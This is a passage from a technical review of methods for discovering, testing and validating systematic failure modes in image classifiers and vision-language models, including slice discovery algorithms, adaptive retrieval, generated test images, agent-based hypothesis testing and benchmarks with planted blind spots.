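One group consisted of landbirds that the model called waterbirds, often in pictures with a lake. The model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The wrong size and the lake together pushed it towards the wrong label. Someone looking at the pictures would probably blame the water, but the model got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background can't be the whole explanation.

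In other groups, every named concept was right and only the label was wrong. This usually happened with combinations of concepts that were rare in training, such as blond men without big noses, who made up about 1.5% of the men. These groups call for more examples of the combination, whereas the first kind calls for better recognition of a concept.

On four datasets with known failures, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical pictures in CB-SLICE's groups belonged to the right failure. CB-SLICE did better than Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight in nearly every comparison and roughly matched the best of them in the rest. Part of its lead probably comes from grouping only errors, which removes many pictures that belong to no planted failure.

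However, developers must train a special kind of model on pictures labelled for every concept, and most classifiers in use are not of this kind. If the list has no concept for coat colour, the explanation will have to be in terms of whichever other concepts the colour affected.

### The part left to people

Language models now generate most of the attributes and hypotheses, but they lack information about which conditions a particular system has to handle. Gannamaneni and colleagues get these conditions from safety experts, who specify where and when a system should work. For a self-driving car, they might include a pedestrian's age, the colour of their clothing and how much of them is visible. When a weakness is described in these terms, developers know which pictures to collect and can use the description in the safety case they have to make anyway.

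Researchers disagree about how early to involve people. Ghosh and colleagues keep people out of the discovery step to avoid adding human bias, and ask doctors only to confirm the results. But language models have biases of their own. For a group of errors on women's faces, *CB-SLICE* reports that one captioning method gave "native" as the explanation and Domino gave "man". A doctor who sees only finished hypotheses also can't add any that the language model missed. The Apple team's working version of *GH-ESD* involves people earlier, letting users discuss hypotheses with a chatbot and choose which to test.

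Checking tags takes less expertise, and as the white dogs show, a reviewer learns most from checking pictures tagged with a rare attribute. When few pictures have an attribute, wrongly tagging even a small share of the others can produce more false tags than true ones.

Deciding which failures matter is harder to automate. HiBug2 ranks slices by accuracy, and CB-SLICE ranks them by how consistent their errors and concepts are. Neither ranking accounts for the harm an error causes. A mislabelled teddy bear and an untreated collapsed lung would rank equally if their scores were the same, and only someone who knows how people use the classifier can judge which error is more serious.

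### Errors without a name and names without a cause

Some errors fit none of the listed attributes. *CB-SLICE* found a group of handwritten 3s that the model read as 2s. The concepts identified the two digits, but none described the stroke shape that made these 3s look like 2s. Someone has to look at the pictures to find it. A developer can estimate how much a list misses by counting the errors that fall in none of the reported slices. If half of the errors fall outside the slices, either the attributes miss something important or many of the errors have no pattern.

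Clustering the leftover errors together with correctly classified pictures could then suggest new attributes. This combines the two orders of work and makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, because the list gives the common failures readable names while the clusters point to pictures that the list does not yet describe.

A description can also fit a group perfectly and still name the wrong cause of its errors. Patients who can't stand for an X-ray are usually sicker than those who can. The extra errors on AP images could come from the blur, the position of the body, or other signs of illness that the classifier mistakes for fluid. "AP images" describes the group correctly in all three cases, but sharper images would help only if blur is the cause. Telling the causes apart requires images in which only one of them changes.

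## Testing a suspected failure on new images

A fixed test set may contain too few white dogs to show whether a classifier fails on them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so if one dog in 25 is white, a dog class contains about two white dogs. An accurate classifier also makes too few errors to show a pattern. If it gets 90% of the class right, it makes only five errors.

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that classifiers are most likely to make systematic errors on kinds of picture that were rare in training, and that these are usually rare in the test set too. They may become common after deployment, for example when a company starts selling its system in a snowier country.

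To avoid this, an investigator can use the description to find matching pictures in a much larger collection, or to make some with an image generator, and then count how many the classifier gets wrong.

### Twelve errors in 40 pictures

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of all dogs wrong. Someone who suspects that it fails on white dogs finds 40 new pictures of them, and the classifier gets 12 wrong, or 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true error rates that fit this result:

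interval = [p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.30, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 18% to 45%, entirely above the base rate of 10%. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 40 would contain 12 or more errors only about once in 2,600 tries. The suspicion is therefore very likely right, but the error rate on white dogs could be slightly less than double the base rate or more than four times as high. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 pictures. These must also show different dogs, since ten photographs of the same dog provide little more information than one.

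The calculation is valid only if the pictures weren't used to form the hypothesis. Suppose an investigator suspected a problem with white dogs after seeing the classifier get eight of them wrong, then found 32 more, of which the classifier got four wrong. Combining the two sets gives 12 errors in 40 again, but the first eight were chosen because they were errors, so they couldn't have counted against the hypothesis. The 32 new pictures alone give an error rate of 12.5%, with an interval of 5% to 28%, so the classifier may be no worse on white dogs than on other dogs.

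The same applies to groups that an algorithm picks out of thousands. If each of the 3,040 two-tag combinations in the earlier example covered 40 pictures and the true error rate were 10% in all of them, about one combination would contain 12 or more errors by chance. Another 40 pictures with the same two tags would probably contain about four errors.

Reusing existing pictures to test a hypothesis does less harm if the classifier's errors on them did not influence the hypothesis. Some hypotheses in *GH-ESD* come from the task description alone, so it is fair to test any one of them on existing pictures. But the method tests many hypotheses and keeps those that pass, so the ones it keeps still need a test on new pictures.

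### How AdaVision works

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built AdaVision, a tool that lets a person follow up a suspicion in a few minutes. The person types a topic, such as "stop sign", and the system then repeats these steps:

1. It finds pictures that match the topic in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web pictures, by comparing CLIP embeddings.
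2. It runs the model under test on these pictures. The person marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
3. It searches again, using both the topic's words and up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures.
4. It trains two small classifiers on the person's marks. They move likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic pictures to the bottom.

The third step favours confident errors. A picture's chance of selection is proportional to 1 plus the model's confidence if the model failed, and to 1 minus the confidence if it passed. The invented white dog, which the model called a cat with 0.95 confidence, scores 1.95. The grey dog scores 1.55, and a black dog that the model labels correctly with 0.99 confidence scores 0.01. The system averages the embeddings of the selected pictures and picks a random point between that average and the embedding of the topic's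 words. Someone who typed only "dog" and marked two white dogs as failures would soon see more white dogs, perhaps before noticing what the failures had in common.

GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, generates further topics in response to prompts for, say, unexpected places to see a stop sign or conditions that would make one hard to see. A later prompt includes the topics with the highest failure rates so far, so that GPT-3 generates more like them. The person decides which topics to pursue.

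### The user study

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested a large ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, on bananas or brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles or stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes from kitchens or elementary schools. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a reduced version that searched using only the topic's words and offered no suggestions or automatic marking.

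People found nearly twice as many failures with the full version as with the reduced one. A topic counted as a bug once it had 8 failures for the detector or 10 for the other models. Of the 40 people, 28 found at least one bug with the full version and 16 with the reduced one. Twelve found two or more with the full version, compared with one person with the reduced version.

The classifier tended to label kitchen countertops "microwave" even when there was no microwave, and to label witches' hats "cauldron". The detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. The search steers towards failures, so its counts don't show how often a model fails on each topic.

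### Do the topics hold up on new pictures?

Gao and colleagues therefore compared failure rates on new pictures for AdaVision's topics and Domino's automatic descriptions. They used six ImageNet classes and five topics per class from each method. They searched LAION-5B using each topic's name and labelled the first 50 pictures that fitted the topic, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

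| Pictures | ViT-H/14: failure rate | ResNet-50: failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures of the class in general | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation pictures | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, descriptions built from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, descriptions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

People found the AdaVision topics by testing only ViT-H/14, so the high failure rate on ResNet-50 suggests that the two classifiers share many weaknesses.

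The researchers describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, but this depends on the baseline. The ImageNet figure comes from a different source and uses a different definition of failure, which counts an answer as wrong if it names an object that is in the picture but isn't the official label. The fair comparison is with web pictures of the class in general. For ViT-H/14, Domino's 8.6% is more than six times the rate on those pictures, though its advantage is small for ResNet-50.

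These rates also leave out descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the class, which were 62% of Domino's template descriptions and a third of those from the captioning model. Some sensible descriptions missed the reason for the errors. For instance, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures of a woman sitting on a chair with a broom.

The comparison favours AdaVision in one respect, because its users could search five billion pictures. Domino had only the 50 validation pictures per class, on which ViT-H/14 made about six errors, and it had to divide them into five slices. The result therefore shows the value of a larger collection as well as of human judgement.

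### Fine-tuning on the failures

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures, 20 from each of the 30 AdaVision topics. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same number of general web pictures of the six classes. The table gives the accuracy of each version.

| Test pictures | Before | After general web pictures | After AdaVision pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 topics, new pictures from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
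| The 30 topics, pictures from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failing topics in the same six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet as a whole | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The control topics test whether the classifier learned a new shortcut. It had often mistaken lemon tea for consommé, a clear soup, and could have avoided this error by never answering "consommé". The 19 control topics therefore included real consommé. Overall accuracy across the 19 topics did not fall.

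General web pictures also produced more than half of the 18.6-point gain on the first row, so the AdaVision pictures account for about nine points. This is still a large improvement for so few pictures, and it carried over to Google Images. But the test covered six everyday classes and one round of repair. The method would be harder to use for object detectors, because marking a result as failed doesn't give the correct box to train on. LAION-5B is also a poor source of medical and satellite images.

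### Making the pictures instead

Even a very large collection may lack the right pictures. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that retrieval often returned no valid picture of an unusual combination. An image generator can make such pictures on request, and nobody has to label them because the prompt already names the object.

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used this to automate the whole search. They generated pictures with Google's Imagen from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". They ran a ResNet-50 classifier on them and collected its errors, ignoring confusions between closely related labels. They then grouped the errors by the wrong label the classifier gave and by visual similarity.

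The captioning model Flamingo described the pictures in each group in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower". Each caption served as a hypothesis. Imagen generated new pictures from it, and the researchers compared the failure rate on these pictures with the rate for the plain prompt. They then tested the sentences one at a time and dropped adjectives to find a shorter description with a similar failure rate.

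| True label and wrong label | Description found | This error, plain prompt | This error, with description | Any error, plain prompt | Any error, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly, bee | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish, chainlink fence | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% | 6.31% |

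The flower made the classifier about 500 times more likely to call a fly a bee, but the classifier still made this mistake on fewer than one in a hundred images of flies on flowers. The generator can produce enough images to measure such small rates. The researchers generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats to find 20 that the classifier called snow leopards.

They also tested a hunch of their own, that the classifier would make mistakes on Persian cats in snow. It labeled these cats as snow leopards five times as often as it did cats on green backgrounds, and it misclassified 8.15% of them overall. The automatic search had missed this failure, presumably because the plain prompt seldom produced a cat in snow.

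### Do these failures also occur on photographs?

The generated pictures were much easier to classify than real ones. The classifier got 16% of ImageNet's own pictures of Persian cats wrong, 8% of those of flies and 18% of those of crayfish, compared with less than 1% of the pictures generated from the plain prompts. Failure rates on generated pictures are therefore useful for comparing descriptions, but they don't predict how often the classifier will fail in use.

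Wiles and colleagues tested the fly and crayfish failures on photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 per query. The classifier mislabeled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It mislabeled four of the crayfish in nets as chainlink fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures carry over to photographs, but the samples are too small to show this. If the flower made no difference, both fly errors would still fall among the 30 flies on flowers about a quarter of the time. If the net made no difference, all four crayfish errors would fall among the 30 crayfish in nets about one time in 18.

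A larger check covered 36 other pairs of labels, with up to 100 photographs per query and five ResNet-50 classifiers. For six of the pairs, the suspected error was more common with the description than without it. The clearest case was flying robins, which the classifiers labeled as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the suspected error never appeared, with or without the description.

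The researchers suggest that there were too few photographs for the errors to appear. This is plausible for rare errors, since an error with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 pictures. But a small sample doesn't explain the result for the white, fluffy feather boa, which the classifier labeled a Maltese dog in 42% of generated pictures but in none of the photographs. Either the photographs didn't fit the description or the failure depends on how the generator draws feather boas.

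The generator can also draw the wrong thing. Imagen did so for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is more than the classifier's total failure rate on any of the three plain prompts. Longer descriptions can make this worse. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker. If the classifier doesn't label that image a saltshaker, the error is the generator's, so a person still needs to look at a sample of the failures.

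### When more than one thing changes

A test image can show the right object and still give a misleading result. Vendrow and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on plates in grass. Its accuracy was only 2% on pictures that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made from an ordinary prompt. The main problem was that almost all the generated plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The grass mattered less.

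To separate the two effects, they used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator from example pictures. They learned one from ImageNet's training pictures of plates and put it in the prompt in place of "plate". The new pictures looked more like ImageNet's. Accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when the plates were on grass, but it fell to 6% when the plates were empty.

Testing the classifier on Stable Diffusion pictures whose prompts didn't mention grass would probably have exposed the mistake with less effort. Stable Diffusion also generated empty plates for those prompts, so the classifier would have done badly on those pictures too. The base rate should come from the same generator, or the same search engine, as the pictures that test the hypothesis.

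Some failures need several conditions at once, such as a certain colour of car in snow at night. Metzen and colleagues let experts list the conditions that matter, then generate pictures of selected combinations. With large lists, they use combinatorial testing to cover every pair of values without trying every full combination. For a dog that may be white or black, indoors or outdoors, by day or by night, there are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

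- white, indoors, day
- white, outdoors, night
- black, indoors, night
- black, outdoors, day

This saves much more when the lists are longer, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions combine, such as a failure on white dogs outdoors by day.

To limit the effect of badly generated pictures, the method ranks each combination by the classifier's median confidence in the true label. The median barely changes if a few pictures show the wrong thing, or if the classifier makes a moderate number of real errors. In the example with 12 errors in 40 pictures, the other 28 would keep the median high. This ranking is therefore best at finding failures that affect most pictures of a kind.

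### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Wiles and colleagues fixed the order of the steps in advance. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues let a language model choose the experiments instead. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. It can query the vision model, look at the highest-scoring pictures, generate new pictures and edit existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit.

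When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of new pictures, one with the suspected attribute and one without. If the vision model's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational surroundings, but the new pictures scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear. Most runs took two to four rounds, and the limit was ten.

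SAIA therefore avoids testing a conclusion on the pictures that suggested it. However, SAIA may have several chances to pass the test, so its final conclusion should be tested once more on pictures it has not used.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the background has no beach. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods. When the dependency was strong, it judged SAIA's closer to the truth about 60% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference. SAIA did worse when the dependency was unexpected, such as an apron detector that favours men. The researchers suspect that the language model's assumptions led to confirmation bias.

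Models that depended on two attributes were harder still. SAIA found both attributes in four out of five cases when the model required both, but in only one out of five when the model responded to either, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A developer who relied on SAIA could fix one shortcut and leave the other in place.

SAIA also found that YOLOv8, a popular object detector, gives pedestrians higher scores near crosswalks. This dependency is a failure only if the detector misses people elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to count those misses on new pictures.

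### A questioner trained to find failures

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, go a step further and train a model to get better at the search. The target is a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in free text. A second model, the questioner, writes questions about existing photographs. A third, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and whether the target's answer is right. The questioner learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely:

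reward = a · (new meaning + new wording) · valid · wrong − b · (1 − valid)

"Valid" is 1 if the question is clear and the picture can answer it, and 0 otherwise. "Wrong" is 1 if the target answers incorrectly, and 0 otherwise. "New meaning" is high if the question differs from earlier questions about the same picture that the target got wrong. "New wording" is 1 divided by one more than the number of stored questions with the same first two words. For example, a question that begins with "How many" gets 0.1 if nine stored questions begin the same way. The constants a and b set the balance between reward and penalty.

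The novelty terms are there to prevent the questioner from exploiting one weakness, much as Beat the Machine's players could earn bonuses for repeating one kind of error. Without them, the target got 66.7% of valid questions wrong, but the questioner kept using a few templates. With them, the rate was 47.6%, and the questions tested 126 distinct skills instead of 108. The best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%. (The paper's conclusion speaks of 16% more failures than the best baseline, but the figures it gives, 126 and 109, are numbers of skills.)

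Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged these final results, and the researchers used Mechanical Turk to check its judgements, with five people per example. People agreed with Gemini on the validity of 80% of 2,000 questions and on the correctness of 75% of 1,200 answers. The 75% isn't very reassuring, because about half of the answers were wrong, so random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. The researchers report that the human judgements confirm the higher failure rate. But the questions became longer and more complicated during training, and people might also find some of them confusing, such as one about a traffic light to the south-west of a stop sign.

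The verifier in this process checks only whether a question is clear and answerable, and nobody decides whether it matters to the people who will use the model. AdaVision's users, by contrast, could mark a picture as off-topic if it was unrealistic for the intended application.

The failure rate also depends on the questioner's skill, as it does with human searchers. Against a larger and newer target, the small questioner produced a failure rate of 29.4%, and a bigger one produced 39.0%. If the rate falls after an update, a developer can't tell how much the model has improved without also testing the new version with a questioner trained against it.

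## Whether the groups found are real failures

A slice discovery method can return a coherent group of errors even where the classifier has no blind spot. In the earlier example, the slice contains only the 40 errors among 400 photographs of zebras with people, and the classifier gets the other 360 right. Plumb and colleagues use this example to criticise evaluations that score a slice by its error rate alone.

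The problem remains if the slice includes some correct answers. Let e be the error rate of the whole group, and suppose the method picks up a share a of the group's errors and a share b of its correctly labelled pictures. Then

slice error = a·e / (a·e + b·(1 − e))

For the zebras, e is 0.1. If the method selects 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers, the slice contains 32 errors and 18 correct answers, an error rate of 64%. The 50 pictures clearly belong together, but someone looking only at them can't tell that the classifier gets another 342 similar pictures right.

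This mistake is easy to make with slice discovery methods because they group pictures by the classifier's errors as well as by appearance. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore distinguish the error rate of a slice from the error rate of everything that fits its description. They also note that a method could trivially reach a high error rate by selecting every error.

When a method picks the worst of many groups, that group's error rate can be high just by chance, too. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe the problem as using the same data to choose a pattern and to measure it. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether an input is long, and compares the error rates of inputs with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.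 If a property stands out, JANUS tests it again on held-out examples, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

JANUS was also tried on a language model, using 150 questions from one public benchmark and 115 from another. SliceLine, a tool that searches combinations of properties, found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested. SliceLine's groups may still be real, because JANUS often misses real patterns in samples this small. In simulations, it confirmed a real pattern 80% of the time only if the two error rates differed by roughly 36 to 47 percentage points. It confirmed a 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

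*SubROC* (2025), a search method for two-class classifiers, also splits the data. It searches for groups in one part and compares each group's result on the other part with the results of 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. It then corrects for the number of groups tested.

Held-out pictures can correct for chance, but they don't solve the zebra problem if the method also uses errors to decide which of them join the group. The held-out group will then be as unrepresentative as the original. A fair test has to choose pictures by what they show, whether or not the classifier got them right.

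### Classifiers with known blind spots

Measuring how often a method is right requires knowing all of a classifier's blind spots, which isn't practical with photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple drawings and trains classifiers to have particular blind spots. Each drawing has a background and may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or some text. The objects vary in size, colour and texture, and the classifier has to decide whether there is a square.

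A blind spot is a combination of features, such as orange striped squares with text on a speckled background. Every training drawing in a blind spot has the wrong label, so the classifier learns to mislabel such drawings. The researchers checked that the classifiers mislabeled nearly all the drawings in the blind spots and got about 99% of the others right.

They then score a method with four measures. Precision compares one proposed group with one blind spot:

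precision = pictures in the group that are in the blind spot / all pictures in the group

If this is at least 80%, the group belongs to the blind spot. Recall uses all the groups that belong to the same blind spot:

recall = pictures in the blind spot that these groups contain / all pictures in the blind spot

If this share is also at least 80%, the method has covered the blind spot. Several groups can cover it together, because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots covered, and the false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups that belong to no blind spot.

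In an invented example, a classifier has two blind spots, 100 white dogs and 50 dogs behind fences, with no dog in both. A method returns four groups that share no pictures:

| Group | Pictures | White dogs | Dogs behind fences | Best precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0.90 | white dogs |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0.89 | white dogs |
| C | 25 | 0 | 22 | 0.88 | dogs behind fences |
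| D | 40 | 10 | 25 | 0.63 | neither |

A and B together contain 85 of the 100 white dogs, so the method has covered that blind spot. C contains only 22 of the 50 dogs behind fences, too few to cover the other blind spot, so the discovery rate is 1/2. The false discovery rate is 1/4 because D counts as belonging to neither blind spot, although 35 of its 40 pictures come from one or the other. If both thresholds were 50%, D would belong to the dogs behind fences. C and D would then cover 47 of those 50 dogs, so the discovery rate would be 1 and the false discovery rate 0.

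### Results on drawings and photographs

Plumb and colleagues trained 100 classifiers with one to three blind spots each and let every method return up to ten groups. They also planted blind spots in classifiers of COCO photographs, again by mislabeling training pictures. These classifiers had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Mislabeling didn't always create the intended blind spots, so they kept only the 65 of 90 cases in which every planted blind spot lowered the detection rate by at least 20 points. In a smaller experiment with Open Images, the blind spots were kinds of bird.

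| Method | Drawings: discovery rate | Drawings: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | Open Images: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even though the thresholds were looser. The precision and recall thresholds were both 50% for COCO, and were 50% and 30% for Open Images. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is about twice the standard error of either method's score, so it isn't conclusive. The top three methods are nearly tied on Open Images.

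The false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look, partly because they leave out every classifier for which a method found nothing. The drawings also hardly test for the zebra problem, because these classifiers get almost everything inside a blind spot wrong and almost everything else right. No describable group has an error rate of 10%, so a coherent group of errors is very likely to be a real blind spot. The photographs could test for the zebra problem, but those classifiers may have blind spots that nobody planted, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the extra groups were false.

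### Several blind spots, narrow ones and untuned settings

All four methods covered a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had two or three instead of one, and more of their groups were false. Discovery rates generally fell on COCO too. Domino's benchmark plants only one blind spot per classifier, so its results may be too optimistic for real classifiers, which can have many.

The methods often failed by combining several blind spots in one group, as in group D. On average, 57% of the pictures in the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed were in such groups, and 42% were in groups with too many unrelated pictures. Spotlight often came closer to finding the blind spots it missed. On average, 46% of the pictures in them were in groups that belonged to the right blind spot but covered too little of it. Another 13% were in none of Spotlight's groups.

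Narrow blind spots are also harder to find. Each feature of a drawing has two equally likely values, so a blind spot defined by seven features contains about a quarter as many drawings as one defined by five. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrow ones. On COCO, all four methods did worse on combinations such as "elephants with people" than on single objects such as "zebras".

The researchers tuned each method on another 20 classifiers whose blind spots they knew. A developer can't do this, and a poor setting can make a method miss many more blind spots. Domino found 72% of the blind spots with its weight γ at 10 but 48% with γ at 5. Barlow found 48% when its decision trees could apply eleven tests to each picture, but only 7% with three. Three tests are probably too few to isolate a combination of five or more features.

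A good average result can hide differences in which blind spots a method finds. Spotlight found 88% of the blind spots whether its minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the collection, but the two settings differed in how well they found broad and narrow ones. Perhaps no single setting finds every blind spot. Running a method with several settings would help, but it would also produce more groups to check.

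### Do planted blind spots resemble natural ones?

The pictures in a natural blind spot are unlikely to have all been mislabeled during training. Plumb and colleagues used wrong labels to create blind spots because the alternatives were unreliable. In 50 further trials, flipping each label in the blind spots with a 50% probability produced all the intended blind spots 36 times, while a 30% probability did so only 5 times. Leaving the drawings out of training never worked, because the classifiers still handled them well.

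They leave open whether planted blind spots differ from natural ones, but there is reason to expect a difference. A classifier trained on wrong labels has to recognise the images in a blind spot to mislabel them, so those images should stand out in its learned representation. A classifier that has seen too few white dogs does not need to represent them separately. SpotCheck and the COCO experiment may therefore overstate how well PlaneSpot and Spotlight find natural blind spots, since both methods use the classifier's own representation.

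Plumb and colleagues also looked at two-dimensional maps, like those PlaneSpot uses, for classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Many known blind spots were visible, but they were messier than the planted ones. Frisbees without dogs or people, for example, looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster. Some low-confidence groups consisted of mislabeled pictures, so the fault was in the dataset rather than the classifier.

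The maps also suggested that an earlier description was too broad. Previous research had found that an ImageNet classifier relies on people's hands to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for a photograph. That would make "tench without people holding them" a blind spot. The researchers tested the classifier on 120 photographs from Google Images. It recognised all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The blind spot therefore seems to be tench underwater, but the evidence is thin because there were only six errors in total.

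### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson and colleagues trained a standard network on COCO photographs and used its natural errors instead of planting any. They tested whether fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning could form correct hypotheses from slices.

The researchers chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors as a baseline, 60 in all. Three students saw each slice without knowing where it came from. Each student looked at its top 20 pictures, with the errors marked, wrote one description of a group on which the model does worse, and then selected the pictures that matched the description. This produced 180 hypotheses.

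To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really matched. They needed at least 15 matching photographs, and found enough for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the performance gap was at least 20 percentage points.

| Slices from | Correct hypotheses | Matching pictures out of 20, on average |
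|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Based on these results, PlaneSpot could be as good as Domino or no better than random errors. The 35% for random errors is surprisingly high, so a developer who looks through errors and guesses will sometimes be right.

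The students found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but this did not make their descriptions reliable. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of pictures that matched a hypothesis didn't predict whether it was correct. The correlation was 0.06, though with only about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.27. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

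This is to be expected from the zebra example, because a slice can consist almost entirely of photographs of zebras with people and still be a poor sample of such photographs. Yet in many earlier evaluations, a slice counted as a success if most of its pictures shared a description.

The students also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 slices from the two algorithms. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. The standard for equivalence was lenient, because it required only one of two annotators to judge a pair of descriptions equivalent. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them judged equivalent.

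Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. In an early pilot, people often named two groups for one slice, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with a striped animal. The main study allowed only one group, so students who saw the same two patterns could choose different ones. Two different descriptions of a slice can also both be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use the disagreement to collect several candidate groups, which it would then have to test.

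### How much the retrieval method matters

The percentages of correct hypotheses depend heavily on how the researchers found and compared the test photographs. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all the broccoli photographs. If the model detects broccoli in 60% of the photographs that match a hypothesis, that rate is 28 points below the first figure and 2 points above the second.

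The main analysis compared each hypothesis with CLIP's 100 typical photographs, so that both samples would have a similar bias. Johnson and colleagues also compared each hypothesis with all photographs of the object. In a third version, they kept that comparison but selected photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone.

| Version | All hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
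|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with typical photographs | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compared with all photographs | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Different selection, compared with all photographs | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Domino came first every time and was always significantly better than random errors, so that result is fairly reliable. But the same set of hypotheses could be mostly wrong or mostly right depending on the version, so "73% correct" is not a fixed property of Domino. The third version probably overstates the failures. In a small check with five descriptions, the model was right on 30% of the matching photographs that version selected, compared with 47% for the ordinary selection.

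The test photographs also came from the collection the algorithms had searched, so a sample could include errors the students had already seen. That would make hypotheses look better than they are, especially when few photographs match them. And the samples were small. If the true gap is exactly 20 points, the measured gap will be below 20 points about half the time.

The study covered one network and five everyday objects. Doctors looking at X-rays might describe slices better than these students did, because they know which differences matter, but their slices could also be harder to interpret. The study also left 44 hypotheses untested. These described things that were rare in the collection or hard for CLIP to find, and they likely include narrow blind spots.

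### Later comparisons disagree about the best method

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* compares four methods, including its own, MCSD, on 886 classifiers from Domino's benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 for each kind of planted error.

| Method | Rare slices | Correlation slices | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
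| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |

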